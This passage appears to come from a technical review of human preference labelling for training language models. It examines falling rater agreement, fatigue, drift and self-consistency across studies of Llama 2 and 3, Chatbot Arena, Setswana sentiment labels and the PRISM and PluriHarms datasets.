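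### Fourteen weekly batches

For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, read two answers and picked one. The answers came from two versions of the model, which made them more varied. The rater then graded the chosen answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Raters judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks with separate instructions, and Meta trained a reward model for each.

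Candidates for the work had to pass four tests. In one, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions, and passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, which the researchers attributed to new raters joining and experienced ones working faster. The last three batches supplied 45% of all the comparisons.

The work also became more demanding. The average conversation, including the answer, grew from 547 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. Meta asked raters to begin with simple prompts and move on to complex ones that would teach the model new skills.

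Before each round of tuning, the researchers collected new labels on the latest model's answers to keep the reward model accurate on them. They cited earlier research to support this practice and did not test it themselves. They also collected answers from both the new model and its predecessor, so the raters' choices showed at no extra cost whether the new model had become worse.

### More pairs that raters call close

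A chart in the paper's appendix shows that over the 14 batches, the share of comparisons graded "negligibly better/unsure" rose sharply, while the share graded "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that better models produced pairs of equally good answers, which raters struggled to choose between.

This is probably most of the explanation, but the raters, the prompts and the length of the answers were changing too. A reward model scored answers to the later prompts lower, which the researchers took as a sign that the prompts had become harder. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined public contests in which users ask a question and compare two models' answers. The question's difficulty and subjectivity predicted draws better than the closeness of the models' overall ratings. An "unsure" may therefore reflect the question as much as the answers. It may also come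 from a new rater who is reluctant to commit, or a tired one who has not read to the end, and nobody can tell these causes apart using the chart alone.

The grades were informative, since Meta's final reward models predicted raters' choices far more accurately when the rater reported a clear preference. The table gives each model's accuracy on the kind of comparison it was trained for.

| Rater's grade | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
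|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Accuracy here means matching the rater's label. If raters choose almost at random between two equally good answers, no reward model can match them much more than half the time, so the low figures for "unsure" pairs don't necessarily mean that the reward models were poor. Average accuracy also depends on the mix of grades. If the four grades, from strongest to weakest, made up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a batch, the helpfulness model would be right on 70% of the pairs. With the shares reversed, it would be right on only 62%. Anthropic's reward model also did worse on pairs of high-scoring answers, and part of that drop may have occurred because raters' choices between them were closer to random.

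The grades affected training as well. Touvron and colleagues added a margin, m, to the usual loss:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)))]

In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "unsure", so the reward model had to score a clear winner well above the loser for a low loss. This raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% and made almost no difference on "unsure" ones. The margin also makes the rewards depend on how raters use the scale. If they choose "significantly better" less often, the same two answers will get scores that are closer together.

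### Falling agreement without falling skill

Suppose two raters agree on 90% of clear pairs and 55% of close ones. In an early round, 20% of the pairs are close:

0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 55% = 83%

The model then improves until 60% of the pairs are close:

0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 55% = 69%

Agreement has fallen by 14 points, although the raters judge each kind of pair as accurately as before. A manager who assumed that all pairs were equally hard would infer that the raters' error rate had risen from about 9% to 19%.

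The same arithmetic can hide a real decline. If agreement on clear pairs then fell to 80% while the share of close pairs went back to 20%, overall agreement would rise from 69% to 75%. The share of close pairs could fall this way if a developer introduced harder prompts, on which the model's answers differed more.

Meta's evaluations of its finished models suggest that raters agree less when the models being compared are close in quality. Three raters compared each pair of answers from Llama 2-Chat and a rival model. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lowest for well-matched models, such as the largest Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, and highest when one model was clearly better. In a separate evaluation, raters checked single answers for safety violations. They agreed most about models that rarely broke the rules, with an average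 of 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat, presumably because there was seldom anything to disagree about. Improving a model can therefore lower agreement on preferences while raising it on safety checks.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, used the same raters to compare systems that were close in quality and systems that were further apart. Five experts ranked long research reports by six AI systems, with two experts judging each comparison. Overall they agreed 55% of the time, counting a tie as a separate answer. Agreement was also 55% on reports from the two highest-ranked systems, but 73% on reports from the highest- and lowest-ranked systems. The difference is in the expected direction, but each of the last two figures is based on only about 40 comparisons. The researchers also picked the systems using the same experts' rankings, which tends to exaggerate the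 contrast.

Comparisons between current models can be even closer. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared stories by closely matched models. Their raw agreement was barely above 50%, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07. One rater strongly favoured models that reason before they write, while another tended to prefer their non-reasoning counterparts. The analysis suggested that raters gave different weight to the same qualities, which would make their disagreement mostly a matter of taste.

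### What Meta changed for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of tuning for Meta's next family of models. In each round, raters compared answers from two different recent models and again chose one of four grades for how strongly they preferred the better answer. They could then improve the winning answer by editing it or telling the model what to change. The edited answer ranked above the original winner, so some prompts had three ranked answers. Editing can create a clear difference in quality when the original answers are too close to separate.

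Meta trained a reward model on all the labels collected so far and used it to select the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt as training examples for the policy. It then trained the policy by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a reward model. For DPO, Meta used only the latest batches of labels, because the answers in them came from models most like the one it was training.

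This division affects how much harm a bad batch can do. Earlier labels dilute it in the reward model's training data, but in DPO it may be a large part of what the policy learns from. The latest batches are also likely to contain the closest pairs. However, training on all past labels preserves the standards of earlier raters and instructions, which may be out of date.

Meta left close pairs out of both kinds of training, using only pairs that raters had graded "significantly better" or "better". This filter makes usable labels more expensive as the model improves. If the share of close pairs rises from 20% to 60%, a developer who wants 100,000 usable labels must pay for 250,000 comparisons instead of 125,000. The filter also gives more influence to raters who readily call an answer clearly better, whether or not they are more accurate. Meta also dropped the margin from the loss because its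 benefit had shrunk as the data grew.

As the model improved, Meta made the prompts harder in areas where the model still lagged. Harder prompts can make two answers easier to tell apart again, because one may succeed where the other fails, but they can also make the answers harder to check. Staff also reviewed the labels and gave raters specific feedback. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes these steps but does not measure their effect on the labels.

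### Comparing like with like

A developer can avoid the false alarm by calculating agreement separately for each difficulty level. In the worked example, agreement would then be 90% on clear pairs and 55% on close pairs in both rounds.

There is some evidence that raters' own grades can serve this purpose. In *DesignPref* (2025), designers compared pairs of app screens. Across 20 types of screen, they agreed more on the types where they more often expressed strong preferences (correlation 0.77). For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They chose the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases where their first preference had been strong, and in 17 of 29 where it had been slight. That gap could easily arise by chance in such a small sample, but it is consistent with the other results.

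However, the grades come from the same raters whose work the developer is checking. Suppose that in the first round of the example, very clear pairs make up 60% of all pairs, with 95% agreement, and fairly clear pairs make up 20%, with 75% agreement. Together they give the 90% agreement for clear pairs. If the raters become more hesitant and start to grade the fairly clear pairs as close, agreement rises to 95% on clear pairs and from 55% to 65% on close pairs, even though every rater still picks the same answers. A developer therefore needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the current raters, such as grades from outside experts or the score gap from a reward model that stays unchanged.

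This check needs relatively few labels. A developer needs about 680 clear pairs with two labels each in every round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 90% to 85%. If only 40% of pairs are clear, about 1,700 pairs need two labels each, which is less than 1% of Meta's last batch.

Teams can instead repeat a fixed set of pairs in every round, much as OpenAI's summarisation team did in 2020 with summaries from an early model. The pairs stay equally difficult, so a lasting change in their labels must come from the raters or their instructions. This method works best if the raters have not seen the pairs before, since people may remember their earlier choices.

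But as with OpenAI's control, the set gradually stops resembling the raters' current work. A set drawn from Llama 2's first batch would have contained conversations about half as long as those in the last batch. One compromise is to replace some of the pairs each round and keep enough old ones to compare each round with the one before. But the sampling errors add up over the 13 comparisons between 14 batches, so the error in the total change is about 3.6 times the error in a single comparison.

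### Human labels late in training

Even stable agreement does not guarantee that the labels still improve the policy. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple (2024) tested this on a simulated two-legged figure learning to stand, walk or run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people watched every pair of videos and chose the better movement, declared a tie or said they could not tell. The majority's choice became the label. Other policies learned from synthetic labels, made by a program that always chose the movement scoring higher on a hand-written reward function. The researchers scored each policy on that same function, as a fraction of the score of a policy trained directly on it.

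In the first round, people and the program labeled the same pairs of mostly random movements, and the human labels produced better policies. The scores were 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. The researchers suggest that ties helped, because the program never labeled a pair as a tie and so always ranked one movement above the other, even when people considered both equally bad.

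In the full training runs, policies trained on human labels and those trained on synthetic labels did about equally well until the last round of labels. After that, the policies with synthetic labels scored higher, at 0.96 against 0.61 for standing, 0.91 against 0.80 for walking and 0.60 against 0.53 for running. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people guided the policy less well once its movements were close to the target.

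But agreement among the raters had risen from a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The pairs had apparently become easier to judge, which fits poorly with the researchers' explanation. Perhaps the raters shared an idea of good movement that differed from the reward function, since the figure that learned to walk from human labels actually ran, with both feet leaving the ground. The function also measured the results, so any such difference would have counted against the human labels.

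The researchers also tried training on only the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement. This scored lower than training on 100 random pairs for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), and about the same for running. A simulated figure is very different from a chatbot, but OpenAI's summarisation team had also found that keeping low-confidence labels worked better than dropping them. Both results are reasons to test whether discarding close pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3, removes more useful information than noise.

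## A seven-batch labelling campaign in which agreement fell

Llama 2's raters probably found their work harder because the answers they compared had become closer in quality. Raters can also change while the items stay much the same, through fatigue or drift. Fatigue is a decline in a rater's care or accuracy caused by the amount of work done. Drift is a change over time in the standard that a rater or group of raters applies, whether or not accuracy falls. Rest may cure fatigue, but a rater whose standard has drifted will still apply the changed standard after resting.

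*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) documents a decline in agreement in unusual detail. The researchers had three students label the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, and logged the time of every label. Results from three people labelling tweets may not hold for preference labels, but the log allows tests that agreement figures alone do not.

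### From 94% agreement to 68%

The students were undergraduates in African languages and native speakers of Setswana. They practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then worked through seven batches of 500, for 3,565 tweets in all. Each student marked every tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate, and the software did not show them one another's labels.

The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, here 20%. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, which means that any two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. More than half of the fall came between the fourth batch and the fifth, when kappa dropped from 0.82 to 0.64.

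Pooled over the whole campaign, kappa was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by the usual convention for this measure. The pooled figure alone does not show that the last three batches averaged about 0.62. The choice of measure also raises the figure slightly, since a kappa that accounts for how often the students used each label would be roughly 0.70.

Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for signs that the tweets had become harder and found none. Kappa was 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest. It was 0.757 both for tweets that language-detection software identified as Setswana and for those it rated more likely to be in another language. But these are weak tests of difficulty. Most disagreements were between negative and neutral, which the researchers attributed to irony and indirect criticism in social and political tweets, and checking length and language would not detect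 those. Assigning tweets to batches at random would have been a better safeguard, but the paper does not describe this.

### Longer runs and faster work

The researchers attribute part of the decline to students labelling on autopilot. Their evidence is that runs, or unbroken sequences of the same label, grew from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was consistent for two of the three students, who also produced more runs of five or longer from the fifth batch on, when agreement dropped.

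However, the length of runs also depends on how often a rater uses each label. If tweets come in random order and a careful rater gives label i to a share p_i of them, the chance that the next label matches the last is the sum of the squared shares. The average run is then:

average run = 1 / (1 − Σ p_i²)

In the finished dataset, about 15% of tweets were positive, 41% negative and 42% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.56 even without carelessness. A student who began labelling 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average 1.85. That would exceed the paper's proposed alarm threshold of 1.8, although the student might be reading every tweet. Longer runs could therefore reflect fatigue, a shift in standard or a batch with more neutral tweets. Shuffling each student's labels within a batch and recomputing the average would separate fatigue from the other two explanations,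 because only the order of the labels would change.

The students also worked faster, but this looks like the effect of practice. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. The largest gain in speed came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and the students had already stopped speeding up when agreement fell sharply. The times between labels were also nearly identical for tweets on which all three agreed and tweets on which all three disagreed.

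Tiredness from long sittings also does not explain the drop in agreement well, since the students split later batches into more sessions with longer rests. If fatigue played a part, it was probably a loss of interest over weeks.

The paper reports in one place that confusion between negative and neutral grew in the later batches, and in another that this confusion was stable while disagreement rose across all pairs of labels. The difference matters because students whose standards had moved apart would disagree more at one boundary, whereas inattentive students would make mistakes of every kind. A table of disagreement rates for each pair of labels and each batch would show which account is right.

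### Labels made within a minute of each other

The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and the last student's label on the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy, read borderline cases in similar ways and have done no other sessions in between. They recommend that all raters finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label together in online sessions.

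Differences between batches may explain much of the pattern, but not all of it. The average interval was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last, so short intervals came mostly from the period when agreement was high, whatever the reason. If the interval made no difference within a batch, agreement on the tweets with short intervals should average no more than 0.92, the figure for the best batch. Agreement on the 2,148 tweets with the longest intervals should average at least 0.68, even if they all came from the worst batches. The gap should therefore be at most 0.24, but it was 0.33.

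Within batches, kappa was 0.18 lower when the labels were more than a minute apart than when they were closer together, and it stayed at that lower level for intervals of up to a day. Slow changes in the students' standards would not produce this pattern, because drift over days should lower agreement gradually as the interval grows. The middle groups are small, but the first drop is about four times its sampling error.

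The timing makes it reasonable to ask whether the students talked to each other or looked at each other's screens, though the paper does not raise the possibility and nothing in it shows that they did. Two people who take 12 and 15 seconds per tweet will be a minute apart after 20 tweets. Yet three students supposedly working separately stayed within a minute of one another on 901 tweets, a quarter of the total. They also agreed about 98% of the time, although the researchers consider political tweets in that language ambiguous, and independent readers should have disagreed on some of them.

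The near-perfect agreement could also have innocent explanations. A student who skipped a hard tweet and came back to it later would have moved it into a longer interval, leaving the easy ones in the first group. Having just read the same tweets may also have pushed the students' labels in the same direction. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), a rater noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective. Such an effect would have to be strong to produce near-perfect agreement.

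The researchers released the timestamps, so others can check whether one student's label usually came first and whether agreement dropped when the three stopped working at the same times. If the students did confer, agreement in the early batches was inflated, and 0.65 may be closer to what independent readers achieve on these tweets. In that case, shared sessions would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

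The university calendar could also explain the fall in agreement. The first three batches fell in ordinary lecture weeks in March. The fifth ran from 10 to 18 April, when the academic quarter ended with tests and deadlines, and the seventh stretched over a month towards the end of the semester. The researchers believe that academic pressure made the students spread their work over more days, which lowered agreement. But pressure could also have lowered it directly, by leaving the students less attention for the tweets. In that case, a 48-hour deadline in a test week might make the labels worse. With one group of students and one calendar, nobody can separate these effects.

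### Workers who stayed accurate for months

Much larger studies show that long repetitive work does not always reduce accuracy. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed Mechanical Turk workers through three image-labelling projects that lasted three to nine months. Workers described parts of images in one project, wrote questions and answers about images in another, and checked other workers' questions and answers in the third.

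The analysis covered people who had completed at least 100 tasks, or five to seven hours of work. Between the start and end of their time on a project, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for image descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions. Checkers agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at first and 89.0% at the end, while the time they took per item fell by about a quarter. The most active 1% of those describing images worked about 45 eight-hour days each. A worker's accuracy on the first five question-writing tasks predicted accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4 points, half the error from assuming that everyone was average.

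About 7% of the people writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions repeated generic phrases that would suit almost any picture. Their work was nearly useless, but the accuracy figures did not reveal the problem because the phrases were correct. A preference rater who always picked the longer answer might go undetected in a similar way.

These workers could also leave whenever they liked, which was presumably harder for the Setswana students, who had 3,500 tweets to finish. In an experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues set a minimum score of either 70% or 96% on test questions and rejected work from people who fell below it. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, so the stricter requirement did not make people more careful. Of 267 workers who could see their score and the 96% requirement, 200 stopped after dropping below it. People who tire may leave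 in the same way, so the long records may come from those who could keep going. A contractor with a weekly quota is probably closer to the students' position.

The study would also have missed fatigue within a day. It measured progress as a share of each worker's total tasks, so a lapse every evening followed by recovery every morning would average out. Workers' judgments were also unlikely to drift, because the questions concerned visible facts. When new workers voted on 15,000 of the same items six months later, the majority verdict was the same 99.3% of the time.

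### Preference raters within a session

There is little research on how preference raters change as they work, and Broukhim and colleagues knew of none before their own study, which also measured how reliability grows with the number of raters. Each rater scored the replies to 20 prompts, in sessions that averaged 27 minutes for text and 47 for audio. Raters sped up during the session, especially in text, but their scores did not shift. Audio scores changed by an estimated 0.03 points on a 100-point scale, give or take about one point, for each standard deviation of position in the session. The change for text was not significantly different. The researchers concluded that sessions of up to an hour are workable.

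Steady average scores do not prove that raters kept paying attention, because a rater who stopped reading and kept putting the slider near 70 would also show no shift. A more informative test would be whether late-session scores still separated good replies from bad ones.

In one version of a follow-up experiment, 22 raters heard the whole conversation in a single synthetic voice, and 10 of them (45%) gave nearly uniform scores, compared with 9% of raters in a version with two voices. When the researchers split this group by speed, the faster half did not distinguish between replies at all in their scores, while the slower half behaved normally. The researchers could not tell whether the single voice had bored people or the sample was unlucky.

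Careless raters could thus be identified by their speed here, though speed predicted nothing in the Setswana study. Broukhim and colleagues compared fast people with slow people, whereas Abdulmumin and colleagues compared the time spent on different tweets. Even when people are compared, a fast pace is only a reason to check a rater's work more closely. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories, and their typical time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Finishing both stories in 108 seconds requires reading at least 500 words a minute, with no time left for the ratings. But the researchers noted that their unusually fast rater was a professional reader who kept a steady pace. Removing this person changed the overall result by 2 to 4 points, about as much as removing some of the much slower raters.

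One paper, Du's *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), reports a decline in quality. Du divided 15 professional raters into three groups of five and gives an hourly "quality degradation rate" of 0.08 for plain choices, 0.06 for a five-point scale and 0.03 for a new method using sliders. But Du does not explain how quality was measured, and with such small groups the differences could easily be due to who was in which group. It is still unknown how long a preference rater can work before quality falls.

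### Voters who became harder to please

The evidence for drift in preference data is much stronger. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad".

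Over the whole period, 17.1% of these votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that voters had judged often in both years. A change in who was voting cannot fully explain the rise, because the share also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address. The later people arrived, the more often their first recorded vote was "both are bad". The voters wrote their own prompts, which may have become harder, but the share still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. Chen and colleagues think people came to expect more as models improved, though reading the responses more closely could have had the same effect.

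The choice between two answers was far more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change over more than seven months, within a margin of about two points either way, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, but there were few votes then. The 2024 result supports OpenAI's decision in 2019 to replace scores from 1 to 10 with a choice of the best answer. It also suggests caution with labels that depend on a threshold, such as Meta's grade of "significantly better", though the study did not test grades of that kind.

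The drift was largely the same across models, so the researchers could estimate it from some pairs and remove it from others. For 18 frequently judged models, the average rise was 1.40 points a month before this correction and 0.19 after it. Repeating a fixed set of comparisons, as OpenAI's summarisation team did, therefore helps against such drift, whereas measuring agreement does not, because voters who all become stricter together may still agree just as often.

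Shared drift could also affect the choice itself. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional reassurance. Suppose that a fifth of labels come from such raters and that stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the reassuring answer. An evenly matched pair then splits 53 to 47, and the reward model gives the reassuring answer an advantage of about 0.12. This error is small for one pair, but it is systematic and could recur across many prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that stress shifts raters' preferences this way, and most of what is known about stress in this workforce comes from people who screen harmful content.

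### Telling fatigue from drift

The four signs that a labelling team can most easily record differ in how well they separate the two.

| Sign | Fatigue | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Position in session | Accuracy falls during a session and recovers after rest | Little change within a session, and rest does not reverse it |
| Run length | Longer than in the same labels shuffled | Changes only as far as the mix of labels changes |
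| Response time | May become too short for reading, or erratic | No typical change |
| Agreement by batch | Falls even on easy items | Falls if raters' standards move apart, but not if they move together |

Position in the session is probably the most useful evidence for identifying tiredness, because a change of standard would not easily explain recovery after rest. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites a study of trainee radiologists whose performance fell over each working day, partly recovered after midday breaks, and recovered less towards the end of the week. A change of standard can look quite different. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether uses of antithesis in research papers were annoying. One called 5.6% of passages from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was judged on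 a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, whereas tiredness would more likely have produced a slope there than a jump between batches.

Run length works better for preference labels than it did for tweets if the software shuffles which answer appears on the left. A careful rater then chooses left and right about equally often whatever their taste, so the average run should be 2, and a change of taste cannot lengthen it. Some long runs will still occur by chance, about 16 runs of five or more in 500 careful labels. The measure catches people who click the same side repeatedly but misses those who click at random.

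Response times need to be compared with the length of the material and with other raters' times, because almost everyone speeds up with practice. Agreement by batch is the least specific sign of a problem with the raters, since it can fall when the responses in each pair become closer in quality and rise when raters begin to confer.

A change of staff can also look like drift. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied reviewers who scored recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI system. When a stricter reviewer joined, the system's improvement seemed to level off. The two reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches, so the researchers could estimate the difference in strictness and remove it, and the improvement reappeared. This correction assumes that each reviewer's strictness stays constant. If both had become stricter together, the system would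 have seemed to improve less than it did, and comparing their scores on the shared batches would not have revealed the error. Rescoring some of the earlier recordings could have revealed it.

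## Raters who score the same answer differently on different occasions

To check whether a rater has changed, an organiser can show them an item they have already labelled, without telling them it is a repeat. The rater's self-agreement is the share of repeats they give the same label. Since the rater and the item are the same, a different label cannot result from the answers being closer in quality or from another rater being stricter.

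*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) takes three kinds of reliability from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff. Stability means that one person gives an item the same label over time, reproducibility means that different people give it the same label, and accuracy means that labels match a known standard. Poor stability harms the other two. Yet *Consistency is Key*, a systematic review of language research by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), found that researchers rarely report raters' agreement with themselves. Cost is probably one reason, because a repeat label costs as much as a new one and adds no new item to the training data.

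### What a repeat adds to an agreement figure

Two raters may disagree because each of them wavers or because they have lasting differences. Suppose that on a given pair, one rater would choose answer A on a share p₁ of occasions and another on a share p₂, and that each occasion is independent. Then:

self-agreement of the first rater = p₁² + (1 − p₁)²

agreement between the two = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

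Subtracting the second quantity from the average of the two self-agreements gives:

average self-agreement − agreement between raters = (p₁ − p₂)²

The right-hand side is never negative, so under these assumptions people agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with each other, on average. Anthropic, for example, reported 63% agreement. If self-agreement was also 63%, all the disagreement came from raters changing their own answers, and collecting more labels per pair would average it out. If self-agreement was 90%, then 27 of the 37 points of disagreement came from lasting differences between raters, and a larger panel would only measure those differences more precisely.

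There is little evidence on which case is typical of preference labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged chatbot answers twice and repeated their choice on 51 of 75 pairs, or 68%. If Anthropic's raters were as inconsistent, that would explain most of their disagreement, but the two groups did different tasks and one of the samples is tiny.

Self-agreement varies a great deal with the task. For *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one person labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and, when the same formulas recurred weeks or months apart, gave them the same labels at least 99.3% of the time. The author calls this an upper bound, because repeated formulas are the easiest to label consistently. Judgments of hate speech depend on emotional and moral reactions, and *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy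 and Prabhakaran, 2023) warns against assuming that such labels are stable.

Raters can score consistently over time and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two model answers were, and later saw some pairs again with the order reversed. Each rater scored the repeated pairs very consistently, but Krippendorff's alpha between raters was only 0.37 for overall similarity. The raters apparently had consistent but different ideas of what makes two answers similar.

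Reversing the order of the two answers when a pair is repeated is worth copying for preference labels. A rater who always clicks the answer on the left will agree with themselves every time if the order stays the same and never if it is reversed. A rater who clicks at random will agree with themselves about 50% of the time either way.

Low self-agreement between rounds may mean that raters have improved, but only an outside standard can show whether they have. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured what people learned from annotation by having them label the same texts for techniques of social influence before and after their main task.

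### Identical answers with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that some labels record no preference at all, looked for such labels in two public datasets. One was PRISM, which Broukhim and colleagues also used. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with 21 language models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show them the number.

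Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person had scored both exchanges in the pair. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

The 20% figure probably overstates how inconsistent raters were, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the scores may have differed because the answers did. The paper also puts the median rater's share of inconsistent pairs at 56%. But an appendix mentions that in earlier drafts only about 27% of PRISM raters had any inconsistent pair, which would make the median zero. The 56% seems to come from a much wider pool of pairs, many of which probably had different answers.

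The researchers then took the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same, and sorted them by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
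| Task confusion | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a user's statement about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

These percentages do not measure how common each problem is in PRISM. The researchers chose the 44 cases because the scores differed, and they do not report how many identical items got similar scores both times, so the 44 could come from 60 repeats or from 500.

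The sorting also depended heavily on the topic of the exchange. The researchers could not think of any preference someone might have about a greeting, so they put all 18 cases with generic content in the first group. A bored or careless rater could have produced the same scores.

These scores also probably did not all come from different occasions. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM shows two answers from the same model together, and short answers will sometimes be identical. One of the 44 prompts was "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person." Few people would type that in two separate conversations, so the rater probably saw both copies of the answer at once. Different scores would then suggest an imprecise slider or careless reading, not a change of mind. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which could mean the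 rater never moved the slider, if it started in the middle.

In the 44 selected cases, the scores differed by 35 points on average. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring on a scale is more demanding than ranking and adds some noise to each person's scores. If a developer converts such scores into preference labels without treating small differences as ties, the data may include a preference between two copies of the same text.

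### The same request in different words

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. No one rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words, and on these a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

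When raters change their scores, the changes can cancel out or shift the average, as two of these pairs show. One pair was about how to find weaknesses in an app by reverse-engineering it. About 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average was 48.2 for one wording and 49.3 for the other, so the changes cancelled out. The other pair was about how to override the safety controls of a nuclear reactor. A similar share of raters (24%) changed their score by more than 30 points, including one who went from 100 to 0, but the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Adding more raters would average out changes that go in both directions, but it would not remove a shift like the one in the reactor pair.

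The two reactor prompts may not be requests for the same thing. The one with the lower average is about how to "maximize reactor power output", which some raters may have taken for an ordinary engineering goal.

### Less consistent raters and milder verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues found that, in the same harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. If inconsistency were only random error, the two averages should have been about the same. This is the result that matters most for reward models, because they can learn a systematic error like this as if it were a preference.

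However, the measure of consistency here was not self-agreement, since nobody rated a prompt twice. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. But prompts within a theme can differ in severity, and a careful rater should score those that do differently.

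The ratio may therefore partly measure strictness. Suppose two raters score every prompt either 0 or 100 and would give exactly the same scores again. The strict one gives 100 to 80% of all prompts, including all five in some theme, so the variance within the theme is zero and so is the ratio. The lenient one gives 100 to 40% of all prompts, including two of the five, and gets a ratio of about 1.25. The lenient rater looks less consistent only because their threshold falls in the middle of the theme. This could explain at least some of the strong correlation (−0.65) the researchers found between the ratio and a rater's average harm score. Showing raters some prompts twice would show whether lenient raters are really less consistent.

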